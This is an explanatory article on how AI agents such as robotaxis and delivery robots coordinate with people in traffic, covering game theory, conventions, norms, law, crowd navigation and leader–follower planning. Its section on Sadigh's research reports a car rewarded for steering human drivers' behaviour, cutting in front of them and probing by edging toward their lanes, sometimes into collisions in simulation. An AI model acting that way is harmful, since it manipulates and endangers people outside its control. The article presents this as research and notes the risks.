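# How AI agents coordinate with people in traffic and other shared spaces

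## What it takes to share a space with people

Human–AI coordination in shared spaces is the problem of getting an AI agent to move, wait and act sensibly among people who never chose to deal with it. An *agent* here is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a vehicle, a delivery robot or a program that shares a task with a person. The most visible agents are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers while software does all the driving. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), drawing on the state regulator's data, put Waymo's driverless rides in California that month at about 1.53 million. The people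 outside those cars are strangers to the software, which cannot negotiate with them beforehand.

For example, suppose a driverless car is coming down a side street as a woman reaches the kerb, and there are no traffic lights or marked crossing. If both keep going, the car hits her. If both stop, they lose a few seconds and then face the same problem again, perhaps by both starting at once. Either can go first as long as the other waits. Each one's best choice therefore depends on what the other will do, which even a perfect map of the street can't show.

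Soni and Fox (2026) explain in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that if a car always stops, people learn that they can step out in front of it every time, and the car may stop making progress at all. In their experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real but very slow vehicle (0.2 metres a second) that sometimes held its speed. When the two were on course to meet, the person went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. The split was nearly even largely because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contest close. Still, either one could go first in the same kind of meeting, so a car that always predicted the same winner would often have been wrong.

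Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a compact way to write this down. A *game* lists the players, what each can do, and each player's *payoff* in every outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, whose phone call drops. Each would prefer that the other call back and pay for the call, but would rather pay than not talk. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

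| | B rings back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A rings back | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. This game has two obvious ones. In the first, A rings and B waits. A would drop from 1 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 2 to 0 by ringing, so neither gains by switching. In the second, the roles are swapped. The street corner has a similar pair of equilibria, but the outcome when both go is far worse, which makes it a version of the game of chicken. In both games, something other than the payoffs has to determine who does what. Among people, that is usually a convention, a social norm or a law.

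### Convention, norm and law

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis of convention in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is still arguably the received view in philosophy. Driving on the right in the United States shows how it works. For Lewis, a regularity in what a population does in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
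2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. (No driver is hoping for a head-on collision.)
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all the others, or all but one, do.
5. There is some incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, on the same proviso.

All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fifth makes a convention arbitrary. In Britain, people drive on the left, which works just as well as driving on the right. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the official rules for British roads, includes the instruction "Keep to the left".

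Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from the economist Robert Sugden that also applies to traffic. In his example, whoever already holds a piece of property fights for it, and the other person backs off. This custom can be stable, but the person who backs off would prefer that the holder broke it, so it fails Lewis's fourth condition. "Whoever got there first goes first" looks similar, because the driver who has to wait would often prefer that the other one hung back. A strict reading of Lewis therefore risks excluding the priority rules that junctions depend on. A looser definition is more useful here: a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because they expect others to follow it.

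Letting a car merge goes slightly against a driver's own interest, whereas nobody needs persuading to drive on the right when everyone else does. When a lane is closing and traffic is crawling, a driver in the open lane who leaves a gap for someone in the closing lane loses a car's length and a few seconds, and gains nothing.

Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* classes traffic rules as conventions and reserves the term *social norm* for informal rules that often conflict with narrow self-interest. Such a norm exists when enough people know the rule and the kind of situation it covers, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes both. The first, an *empirical expectation*, is that enough other people follow the rule in similar situations. The second, a *normative expectation*, is that enough other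 people expect them to follow it too, and may back that up with a *sanction*, which is any response that rewards or punishes conduct. For merging, the sanction might be a wave or a honk. A driver who has just watched ten cars in a row refuse to let anyone in has less reason to believe that others follow the rule, and so much less reason to let someone in.

Norms are hard to infer from people's behaviour because they depend so much on people's beliefs. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, an observer usually sees nothing, and can't tell whether people refrain because of the norm or for some other reason. One of the book's examples is the rule against staring at people one passes. A robot that watched a year of pavement footage would see very little staring, but it would have no evidence that staring is rude unless someone stared and was glared at for it.

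A *law* is a formal rule with formal penalties. The Highway Code's *Introduction* explains how the wording of the British rules separates laws from advice. Rules that say "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements, and breaking one is a criminal offence that can bring a fine, penalty points, a driving ban or, in the worst cases, prison. Rules that say "should" are advice, though a court may still use them as evidence of liability. The speed limit is a "MUST NOT" rule. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* only recommends merging in turn, and only at very low speed, where it is safe and appropriate.

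Drivers' behaviour doesn't follow this ranking. The instruction to keep left is worded as advice, with "should", but drivers hardly ever ignore it. Anyone who did would soon be guilty of dangerous driving, but fear of prosecution is not what keeps people on the left. The speed limit is legally binding, yet Britain's Department for Transport, DfT (2025), found that 43% of cars broke it on free-flowing 30mph roads in 2024. In Police Professional's *Drivers caught at up to 114mph on 30mph roads, RAC data reveals*, Jo Shiner, the chief constable who leads on roads policing, said most drivers now believe there is a culture in which speeding is acceptable. Her claim is about roughly the kind of expectations Bicchieri describes, although "acceptable" describes a permission and the merging norm is closer to a duty.

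One rule can be a convention, a norm and a law at once. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one is visibly acting against everybody's wishes and draws reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency isn't enough to make being a norm part of what a convention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) uses which side of the road people drive on as its example of an informal rule that also appears in formal law. For an engineer, classifying rules probably matters less than knowing what would make people stop following them. A speed limit stays in force however many people break it, but a driver would switch sides of the road at once if everyone else did. If other drivers stopped leaving gaps, most would stop too, some sooner than others.

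The law does not fully settle who goes first at a street corner either. Under the Highway Code, drivers must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and should give way to one waiting to cross a road the driver is turning into. But the Code also warns drivers to look out for unmarked junctions "where nobody has priority", so people there have to work it out between themselves.

### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

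An agent's *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its next action. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and training shifts the policy toward actions that led to higher rewards. In *imitation learning*, training fits the policy to what people did in recorded situations. A newer method is to prompt a *language model*, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, reason and choose actions.

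Each of these approaches has trouble with the rules above. A reward for arriving quickly without a crash is the same whichever side of the road an agent drives on, so agents that train only with one another can settle on a custom no human shares. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a milder version of the problem, in which self-driving cars that performed well among other automated vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at an intersection. An agent that imitates human drivers learns to use the correct side of the road, but may well learn to speed too. A language model has learned from plenty of text about manners, but getting through a street corner is largely a matter of timing. Researchers in this field therefore disagree about how much an agent gains from an explicit model of social norms, beyond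 what prediction, imitation and reward already give it.

Tests of how well an agent coordinates with people come in two kinds. In an *open-loop* test the other party replays recorded behaviour, while in a *closed-loop* test the other party reacts to the agent. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both on a simplified pedestrian-and-vehicle task, first with replayed human trajectories and then with live people. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but at the kerb the replayed behaviour quickly becomes unrealistic. A pedestrian who waited for a fast car in the recording will go on waiting even if the new car has stopped to let her cross.

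### Cooperative AI

Problems like these belong to *cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues define as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguish it from alignment, which aims to make a machine's preferences match what its user or owner intends. A robotaxi could serve its passenger flawlessly and still endanger the woman at the kerb, who isn't its customer. Cooperative AI takes into account the preferences of everyone involved.

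Much depends on how far those preferences agree. They can range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, to pure conflict, as in chess. Cases in between have *mixed motives*. At a street corner, for example, both sides want to avoid a collision, but each would rather go first. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each, and one looks only at how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority leave some common interest. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs in life, and they state a belief about that without giving data. They have better evidence that machine-learning research gives more attention to pure conflict than economics does. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on pure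 conflict, against 2% in economics.

They group the skills that cooperation needs into four capabilities, with driving examples for each. *Understanding* means taking proper account of what one's actions will do, and of what other people will do, want and believe. For example, an agent may need to judge whether a pedestrian walking fast with her eyes on her phone has noticed the car, or whether a driver is trying to cut across several lanes in a hurry. Understanding also covers local conventions. The definition doesn't require deliberate reasoning, so a policy that has adapted to people's habits by trial and error counts even if it makes no explicit predictions about them. The definition therefore leaves open whether an agent needs a separate model of norms.

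*Communication* runs in both directions. When a police officer waves a self-driving car through an intersection, the software has to interpret the gesture. When the car waits in a narrow car park for another car to pull out, the drivers behind can't know why it has stopped unless it can signal the reason. Signals work only when both sides already share some background, called common ground, and a signal may be a bluff when their interests conflict.

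Sometimes people and agents understand each other perfectly but fail to cooperate because one can't rely on the other's promise. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if A is sure to keep moving and not stay in B's lane. Similarly, a driver who is blocking traffic while waiting for a parking space would let others past if they could guarantee not to take the space. *Commitment* is the ability to make such promises believable, but it can make threats believable too. A car that convinced other drivers it would never brake could force them to give way. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

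*Institutions*, in the paper's broad usage, are sets of rules that structure behaviour, including the conventions, norms and laws of the road. Its examples from driving are new institutions that AI might help build: congestion charges that adjust to serve human welfare, a navigation app that coordinates many drivers so that some gain and nobody loses, and fair ways to share the video that smart vehicles collect. The question here is what would make traffic better for the whole population, rather than what one car should do, and the paper calls this the planner's perspective. It presents most of these examples as open questions.

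To build an agent that can share the street with people, designers first have to describe the encounter, including its players, choices and payoffs. The agent then needs to predict what people will do and plan for how they will react to it. Since it will mostly meet strangers, training has to prepare it for partners it has never practised with, and records of human behaviour can steer it toward the conventions people already use. Norms are harder to learn. Researchers try to extract them from encounters that went well or badly, or to learn them from approval and punishment. Someone must also decide which human practices are worth copying, since 43% of cars exceed the speed limit. The agent has to signal its intentions and read other people's, and its designers have to choose how readily it yields. They then test it in simulation and on the road. Finally, they check how it affects everyone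 else, including the flow of traffic and the habits people pick up once they know how the machines behave.

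## Describing an encounter as a game

Once designers have written down who is involved, what each side can do and how good each outcome is for that side, they can largely identify the kind of problem they have by asking two questions. Does each side's best action depend on what the other does? If so, do both sides want the same outcome? The answers separate four kinds of encounter, and an agent needs to handle each kind differently.

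| Kind of problem | How to recognise it | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common interest | One outcome is best for both sides | Two people go to lift a table, each standing near a different end | Both spotting the better option |
| Equally good conventions | Several outcomes work, and nobody minds which | Two people meet head-on on a pavement | Knowing the local habit |
| Chicken | Each prefers to go first, and both going is worst | A car and a pedestrian reach a corner together | Something that decides who goes |
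| Prisoner's dilemma | Selfishness pays whatever the other does, yet both lose when both are selfish | Drivers in a jam enter a junction they can't clear | A change in the payoffs, such as a fine |

*Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a game of common interest called Hi–Lo, in which two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without talking. They get $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. The choice looks trivial, and people overwhelmingly choose Hi, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain why, because both choosing Lo is an equilibrium too. Still, an agent that picks the option plainly better for everyone will rarely go wrong.

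When two strangers meet on a pavement, the payoffs are the same whether both keep left or both keep right. If each chose a side at random, they would block each other half the time, so an agent has to know which side people there usually take.

The encounter at the street corner is a game of chicken, which drivers also play with each other. *Negotiating the Traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that must move into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while another car approaches.

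The prisoner's dilemma is easy to confuse with chicken because the two games differ only in which outcome is worst. In both, a driver does best by pushing on while the other holds back, and next best when both hold back. The worst outcome in chicken is that both push on, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is being the only one who holds back. Suppose two queues are merging at walking pace. If nobody leaves a gap, everyone loses some time, but a driver who is alone in leaving gaps keeps losing places. If that is the bigger loss, a driver does better by pushing on whatever the others do. At motorway speed, two drivers who both push on will crash, so the same merge is a game of chicken.

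In a dilemma, the selfish action is best whatever the other driver does, so predicting the other driver doesn't solve it, but changing the payoffs can. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, had 18 students play a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 30 points, mutual selfishness gave each 20, and selfishness against a cooperator earned 40. The students chose the selfish option 92.5% of the time. The experimenters then added a "boobytrap" option, which worked like cooperating except that it earned one point less and left a selfish partner with −100. Selfish choices fell to 8.9%. The students chose the boobytrap about a fifth of the time, although on the standard analysis nobody should, because plain cooperation earns one point more whatever the partner does. The study was one session with a small group, but the drop in selfish choices is far too large to put down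 to chance.

### Mistaking one game for another

A designer who treats a narrow street as a problem of common interest will build cars that optimize only for safety. Christoph Killing, who led a Carnegie Mellon University project on two cars meeting where only one can pass, told Tech Briefs that two such cars "will both pull over". His team gave each simulated car a cooperativeness setting. At the lowest setting, training rewarded a car only for its own speed, and at the highest, the reward was the same whichever car went first. Pairs of highly cooperative cars were so cautious and indecisive that they did as badly as pairs of uncooperative ones. High cooperativeness had turned chicken into a choice between two equally good orders, but the cars still needed a way to settle on one. They did well when each was trained to do the opposite of the other, going when the other slowed and slowing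 when it went. The best policy got through more than 99% of encounters, but only in simulation and only against other software.

Confusing chicken with a dilemma leads to a different mistake. In a dilemma, the best joint result is that nobody takes the selfish action, so it makes sense to penalise it, whereas at the kerb the best result is that exactly one side goes. If a designer treats going first as selfish and penalises it heavily enough, the car will always wait. People then learn that they can step out every time, as Soni and Fox warn.

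Driving on the left is a convention, and it sustains itself. Keeping a junction clear in a jam is a dilemma, and it does not sustain itself, because the more drivers hold back, the more room there is for another to push in. Someone who mistakes a dilemma for a convention will expect good behaviour to continue on its own.

Treating a convention as a contest is less dangerous than treating a contest as a convention. A delivery robot that makes the first error and stops for everyone on a pavement may just get in the way, when moving to the usual side would have let both the robot and the pedestrian keep going. The second error can lead an agent to trust misleading behaviour. Someone who doesn't mind which side she passes on has no reason to mislead anyone about it, but in chicken, a person who fully intends to wait can still gain by looking as if she'll go.

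The game can also differ between encounters on the same street. A pedestrian who is late for a train may value going first much more, and automatic steering that avoids crashes reduces the expected harm if both sides go.

### What a convention is worth

In Yang and colleagues' pedestrian-and-vehicle task, each player starts with 50 points, and whoever crosses first gets 50 more. A player who speeds up or brakes loses about 17 points a second until the starting points run out. If the two collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

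Suppose changing speed carries no penalty, each side chooses once whether to go or wait, and a side that waits always gets 50. The vehicle's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | −100, −150 | 100, 50 |
| Vehicle waits | 50, 100 | 50, 50 |

Either order of passing is an equilibrium. In a third, *mixed* equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that make going and waiting equally good on average for the other side. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle goes. A pedestrian who goes gets 100 if the vehicle waits and −150 if it doesn't, which averages 100 − 250*p*. Waiting gives her 50, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.2. Let *q* be the probability that the pedestrian goes. The same calculation for the vehicle is 100 − 200*q* = 50, so *q* is 0.25.

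With those odds they crash 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25). Each expects 50 points, or 100 together. Any agreed order of passing would give them 150 together, so a convention is worth 50 points in this game. Without one, they lose 20 of those points to crashes and the other 30 to encounters in which both wait, which happen 60% of the time.

The mixed equilibrium is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast, because each side's odds depend only on the *other* side's payoffs. If the pedestrian's crash penalty doubled to −300, the vehicle would go 12.5% of the time instead of 20%, but the pedestrian would step out as often as before, which few frightened people would do. The simplified game also leaves out parts of the experiment. Both players adjusted their speed continuously for about six seconds, and the trial carried on if both hung back. Participants' pay depended on their final rank, so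 points given to a partner could count slightly against them.

An agent that has to assume one of the two orders can decide which is safer with *risk dominance*, a test proposed by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. For each equilibrium, the agent works out what each side would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one.

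- **Vehicle first:** a vehicle that waited anyway would lose 50 points, and a pedestrian who went anyway would lose 200. The product is 10,000.
- **Pedestrian first:** a pedestrian who waited anyway would lose 50, and a vehicle that went anyway would lose 150. The product is 7,500.

Going is worthwhile for the vehicle if the chance that the pedestrian also goes is below 25%, while the limit for the pedestrian is 20%. It is therefore less risky to assume that the vehicle goes first, which is also the order that people in the experiment favoured when neither side had a head start.

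The test favours the vehicle because it has less to lose in a crash, which is a poor reason to give it priority. British law, by contrast, gives priority to the pedestrian at a zebra crossing. The test also leaves both sides waiting when neither knows what the other will do. If each puts the odds at fifty-fifty, going would average 0 points for the vehicle and −25 for the pedestrian, compared with 50 for waiting.

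### What a traffic light does

A traffic light solves the problem by giving both sides a signal they can act on. Suppose it shows green to the vehicle half the time and to the pedestrian the other half, and whoever doesn't have green sees red. A driver who sees red knows that the pedestrian has green and will probably go, so driving on would bring −100 points, while waiting brings 50. A driver who sees green can expect the pedestrian to wait, so going brings 100 instead of 50. The same reasoning holds for the pedestrian, so both do best by obeying the light, even without police enforcement. They never crash, and each averages 75 points, an equal share of the same 150 total that a fixed order would give.

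In 1974 Robert Aumann, another game theorist, generalized this idea as the *correlated equilibrium*. A device picks a combination of actions at random and tells each side only its own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no side can gain by disobeying, assuming the others obey and given what its own instruction reveals about theirs. In the mixed equilibrium, each side randomizes independently, so sometimes both go at once and crash. A traffic light avoids this, if both obey, because it chooses their actions together.

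Anything that both sides can see, such as who arrived first or who is already in the lane, will also settle who goes first, as long as both interpret it the same way. A pedestrian who thinks she arrived first should go only if there is less than a 20% chance that the driver disagrees. When the two arrive almost together, the chance may well be higher than that.

### The deal they would have struck

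Many encounters have no light and no agreed cue, yet people usually get through them. Chater and colleagues argue that drivers can't do this by prediction alone, because if driver A bases a prediction of driver C on what C predicts about A, the reasoning is circular. They also doubt that any fixed list of rules could cover the variety of situations on the road. They turn instead to *virtual bargaining*, a theory set out by Misyak and Chater. According to this theory, people act on the deal they would have struck if they had been able to talk, and they don't need to talk if that deal is obvious to both.

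Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads* describes two vehicles meeting on a narrow country lane. If one has only a short way to reverse, the drivers would probably agree, if they could discuss it, that this one should back up, so its driver does so without any discussion. If the other vehicle is a tank, the tank goes first whatever the layout. The agreement the drivers imagine reflects their bargaining power and may not be fair.

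Misyak and colleagues formalize this by calling an agreement *feasible* if neither side's most profitable way of breaking it would hurt the other. In their account, people choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains, where each side's gain is measured from what it would get without a deal. This rule selects Hi in the Hi–Lo game but doesn't select anything in the simplified crossing game. Without a deal, each side can expect 50 points from the mixed equilibrium. If the vehicle goes first, it gains 50 and the pedestrian gains 0. If the pedestrian goes first, the gains are reversed, so both products are zero. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first would give each side an average gain of 25, for a product of 625, but strangers at a kerb don't have a coin they can both see.

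That result clearly illustrates a general objection to virtual bargaining, that many deals may be equally plausible. If the driver imagines one and the pedestrian imagines another, they are no better off than before. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) reply in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* that shared background usually singles one out. Their example is a small restaurant table where one seat has a sea view, the seat opposite has none, and the two side seats have a partial view. Two friends will probably take the side seats, but if a chief executive is dining with a new employee, the executive gets the view. The seats are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on what the diners know about each other. Chater and colleagues accept that sometimes no single natural deal emerges, and then the encounter goes badly.

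Experiments on signalling show that people can use shared background knowledge to coordinate with strangers. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes a game with three boxes, one hiding a banana and two hiding scorpions. One player knows which is which and can mark a single box for a partner. Six codes would work equally well, but people mark the banana. When both players know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, the marker typically switches to marking the scorpion, and the partner opens the other two boxes. They do this even though they have a new anonymous partner every time. Both players in this game want the same thing, whereas road users at a kerb would each rather go first. Misyak and colleagues say it is still an open question how much conflict of interest the theory can handle.

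*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises a different problem. Nobody has actually agreed to anything, so it is unclear why an imagined deal should give anyone a reason to act, or to expect that others will. In chicken, a driver who expects the pedestrian to wait has an ordinary selfish reason to go, but it is hard to explain where that expectation comes from. In a dilemma, even expecting the other person to cooperate gives no selfish reason to cooperate, and Misyak and Chater concede that their theory doesn't explain why people so often cooperate in one-off dilemmas.

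Cooperation may work better in small steps. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, assume that people judge a possible deal by its worst case, including the case where the other side breaks it. Two farmers who help with each other's harvest on alternate days each risk losing one day's work. If one farmer did all the helping first, that farmer would risk half the harvest. Merging one car at a time similarly limits the loss, since a driver who lets someone in risks only one place in line.

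All this is hard for a machine because it depends on what people can take for granted about one another. Chater points out that humans share a common design and upbringing, while an AI system must be given the knowledge that comes with them or learn it, and may otherwise imagine a different deal. Chater had GPT-3 in mind, a language model from 2020, and today's models have learned far more about human customs. But even if the car works out exactly what the pedestrian would consider reasonable, she still has to believe that it has, and she must decide within a second or two.

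## Predicting people and planning around their response

The simplest way for an agent to move through a space full of people is to forecast where each nearby person will be over the next few seconds, treat those places as blocked, and then pick the quickest safe path through the remaining space. The agent follows that path for a fraction of a second, then observes the scene again and repeats the process. Engineers call this constant replanning *receding horizon control*. It gives the agent a chance to correct a bad forecast before it causes harm.

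Predicting where people will walk and planning a path around them works well on a quiet pavement but can fail in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this failure the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours, even though a person could have walked through.

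Part of the trouble is that forecasts become less certain further into the future. If a walker's velocity is uncertain by 0.3 metres a second in every direction, their position five seconds from now is uncertain by 1.5 metres. Two people three metres apart then seem to block the whole gap between them.

Much early research went into forecasting people's movements more accurately. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even a perfect forecast of each individual wouldn't be enough. For example, three friends might be walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards a robot. If the robot predicts exactly where each of them would walk if it weren't there, it will find no way through, because those three paths fill the corridor. The friends would actually move over, but the forecast leaves out the robot's effect on them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense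 Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) makes the same argument and adds that most navigation algorithms of the time still didn't model people and robots avoiding each other jointly.

### Forecasting the robot along with the crowd

Trautman's solution was to forecast everyone's movements together, treating the robot as a member of the crowd. The software first works out a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot separately. It then considers combinations of these paths, with one path per person and one for the robot, and gives a lower probability to any combination in which any two of the group come too close at the same moment. The robot's path in the most probable combination serves as both forecast and plan, and the robot takes the first step of that path.

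For example, suppose a person walking towards the robot would, if alone, carry straight on with probability 0.8 and drift to one side with probability 0.2. If the robot also goes straight, carrying on would lead to a near-collision, so the software multiplies that probability by, say, 0.1. That leaves weights of 0.08 for carrying on and 0.2 for moving aside. Given that the robot goes straight, the chance that the person moves aside is therefore 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, and the software treats the blocked path as fairly open.

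The figure in this calculation rose from 20% to 71% without any new information about the person. The increase came from assuming that people and robots rarely walk into each other, which is true only because people are usually paying attention. Experiments are needed to test whether a robot can rely on that assumption.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), tested it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a wheeled robot completed 488 six-metre trips through whoever happened to be there. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and hit the emergency stop if it came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

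| Planner | What it forecasts | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Each person's path and likely destination, ignoring the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | Everyone's paths jointly, without a range of destinations | 89 | 28% |
| Full cooperative | Everyone's paths jointly, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison. The non-cooperative planner had the better model of individuals, since it accounted for the pizza counter and the soda fountain, but it was still unsafe more than twice as often. It tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that without hitting the walls.

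The researchers also tried a reactive planner, which drove straight ahead at whatever speed seemed safe. It was safe by design, but it couldn't get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering by remote control did better than all the software. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when the crowd was nearly shoulder to shoulder, every autonomous planner that kept moving failed regularly.

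The gap between 63% and 19% is too large to be luck, though the operator's presence may have influenced the crowd, and the operator also decided when to stop a run. The bigger limitation is that the stakes were low. The reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 metres a second, and a robot that slow can be wrong about whether someone will step aside without doing much harm, whereas the same mistake by a car at 30mph could injure them severely.

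### Planning around a driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that a self-driving car tends to be defensive and hard to read if it predicts other drivers' paths and stays out of them. Their car instead predicted how the other driver would respond to each action it might take. They modeled this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the car) commits to a plan and a follower (the human driver) picks the best response to it.

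To find its plan, the car has to solve one optimization problem inside another:

1. **Inner problem:** for a given plan of the car's, find the driver's best response, which is whatever gives the driver the highest reward while the car's plan stays fixed.
2. **Outer problem:** among all the plans open to the car, find the one that gives the *car* the highest reward once the driver has responded.

Solving the inner problem requires some idea of what drivers want. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) gets this from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would make recorded driving a sensible choice. The driving was recorded in a simulator, and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars.

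The two problems together are slow to solve because every change to the car's plan changes the driver's best response. Sadigh handles this by calculating how quickly the response changes as the plan changes. Suppose a driver prefers to travel at 30mph but also likes to match the speed of the car in front. The driver's reward for travelling at speed *v* behind a car doing *r* is −(*v* − 30)² − (*v* − *r*)², so the best speed is halfway between 30mph and *r*. If the car in front slows to 20mph, the driver slows to 25mph, and each further 1mph drop slows the driver by another 0.5mph.

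Finding that rate doesn't require trying out different speeds. At the driver's best choice, the slope of the reward with respect to *v* is zero, and it must stay zero when *r* changes. Here the slope is 60 + 2*r* − 4*v*, so raising *r* by 1 adds 2 to it, and *v* must rise by a half to cancel that out. The same method works when *v* and *r* are whole sequences of steering and acceleration, and it makes the calculation fast enough to run in close to real time.

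The resulting manoeuvres look a lot like things human drivers do, though nobody had programmed them. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, straddled two lanes to move a driver into another lane, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. People would probably read the backing up as a polite invitation to go ahead.

Sadigh tried them on ten people in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In one condition, the car's reward covered only speed and avoiding collisions. In the other, the car also earned reward for having a particular effect on the human driver. With this added reward, people drove more slowly, moved left or right as planned, and went first at the intersection significantly more often. Their behavior changed in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

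The experiment shows that a car can change how drivers behave in a simulator when its designers reward it for doing so, but not that this would improve traffic. Having to brake because a car has cut in is a burden on the driver behind, and the car's calculation includes that burden only if its designers add it.

### When the driver doesn't follow

In the leader–follower model, the car chooses and the person reacts. Sadigh also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few moments and has the same preferences as the average driver in the training data. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail against an adversary, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving. However, everyday drivers sometimes look at their phones. If a car merges in front of someone because its model predicts that they'll brake, and they haven't seen it, the two may collide.

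Sadigh's own fix was to have the car find out what kind of driver it's dealing with. The car keeps a running probability that the driver is attentive, and updates it after each thing the driver does. Just watching may not help much, because attentive and distracted drivers both drive straight on an empty stretch of motorway. So the car gets extra reward for actions that help it tell the two apart, such as edging towards the driver's lane.

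For instance, suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive. If 80% of attentive drivers but only 20% of distracted ones would slow down when the car edges over, then seeing the driver slow down raises that probability to 80%. If the car instead stays in its lane, and 95% of attentive drivers and 98% of distracted ones would hold their speed, then seeing the driver do so lowers it only to about 49%.

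In a test, eight people were asked to pay attention while driving in some runs and to play a phone game in others. The car identified the driver's state more accurately by probing than by watching passively. In the intersection scenario, the car inched forward, then stopped or backed up if the driver was distracted. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) shows a car giving up a merge for the same reason.

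Probing can be dangerous, however, because the driver the car most needs to identify is the one least able to cope with a car drifting towards their lane. Sadigh reports that the car's basic reward for safety and progress sometimes led it dangerously close to the human's vehicle, and even into collisions. This happened in simulation, but a car on real roads would need a hard limit on how far it can probe, whatever it might learn.

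Another fix drops the assumption that the human always follows. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* starts with even odds that each nearby driver will lead or follow, and updates them as the cars move. In simulation, the 2021 system handled merges among three other vehicles, whether they were all leaders, all followers or a mix. But the simulated drivers were programmed as either leaders or followers, so they all fit one of the two types in the car's model. Real drivers may switch roles halfway through a merge.

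Another assumption is that people can tell what the car is going to do. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), the follower has to infer the leader's strategy over repeated encounters. A leader that varies its behaviour is harder to predict, so a car might do better with a more consistent strategy than with the one that would be ideal if people already knew it. The paper applies this to a simulated T-junction where the car either stops for a human driver or keeps going, and makes an emergency stop if neither gives way.

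### How much a driver cares about others

A model in which drivers only look after themselves will predict that nobody leaves a gap for a merging car. One way to repair the model is to let drivers care about each other. Psychologists measure this with *social value orientation*, an angle that describes how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome relative to their own:

utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward

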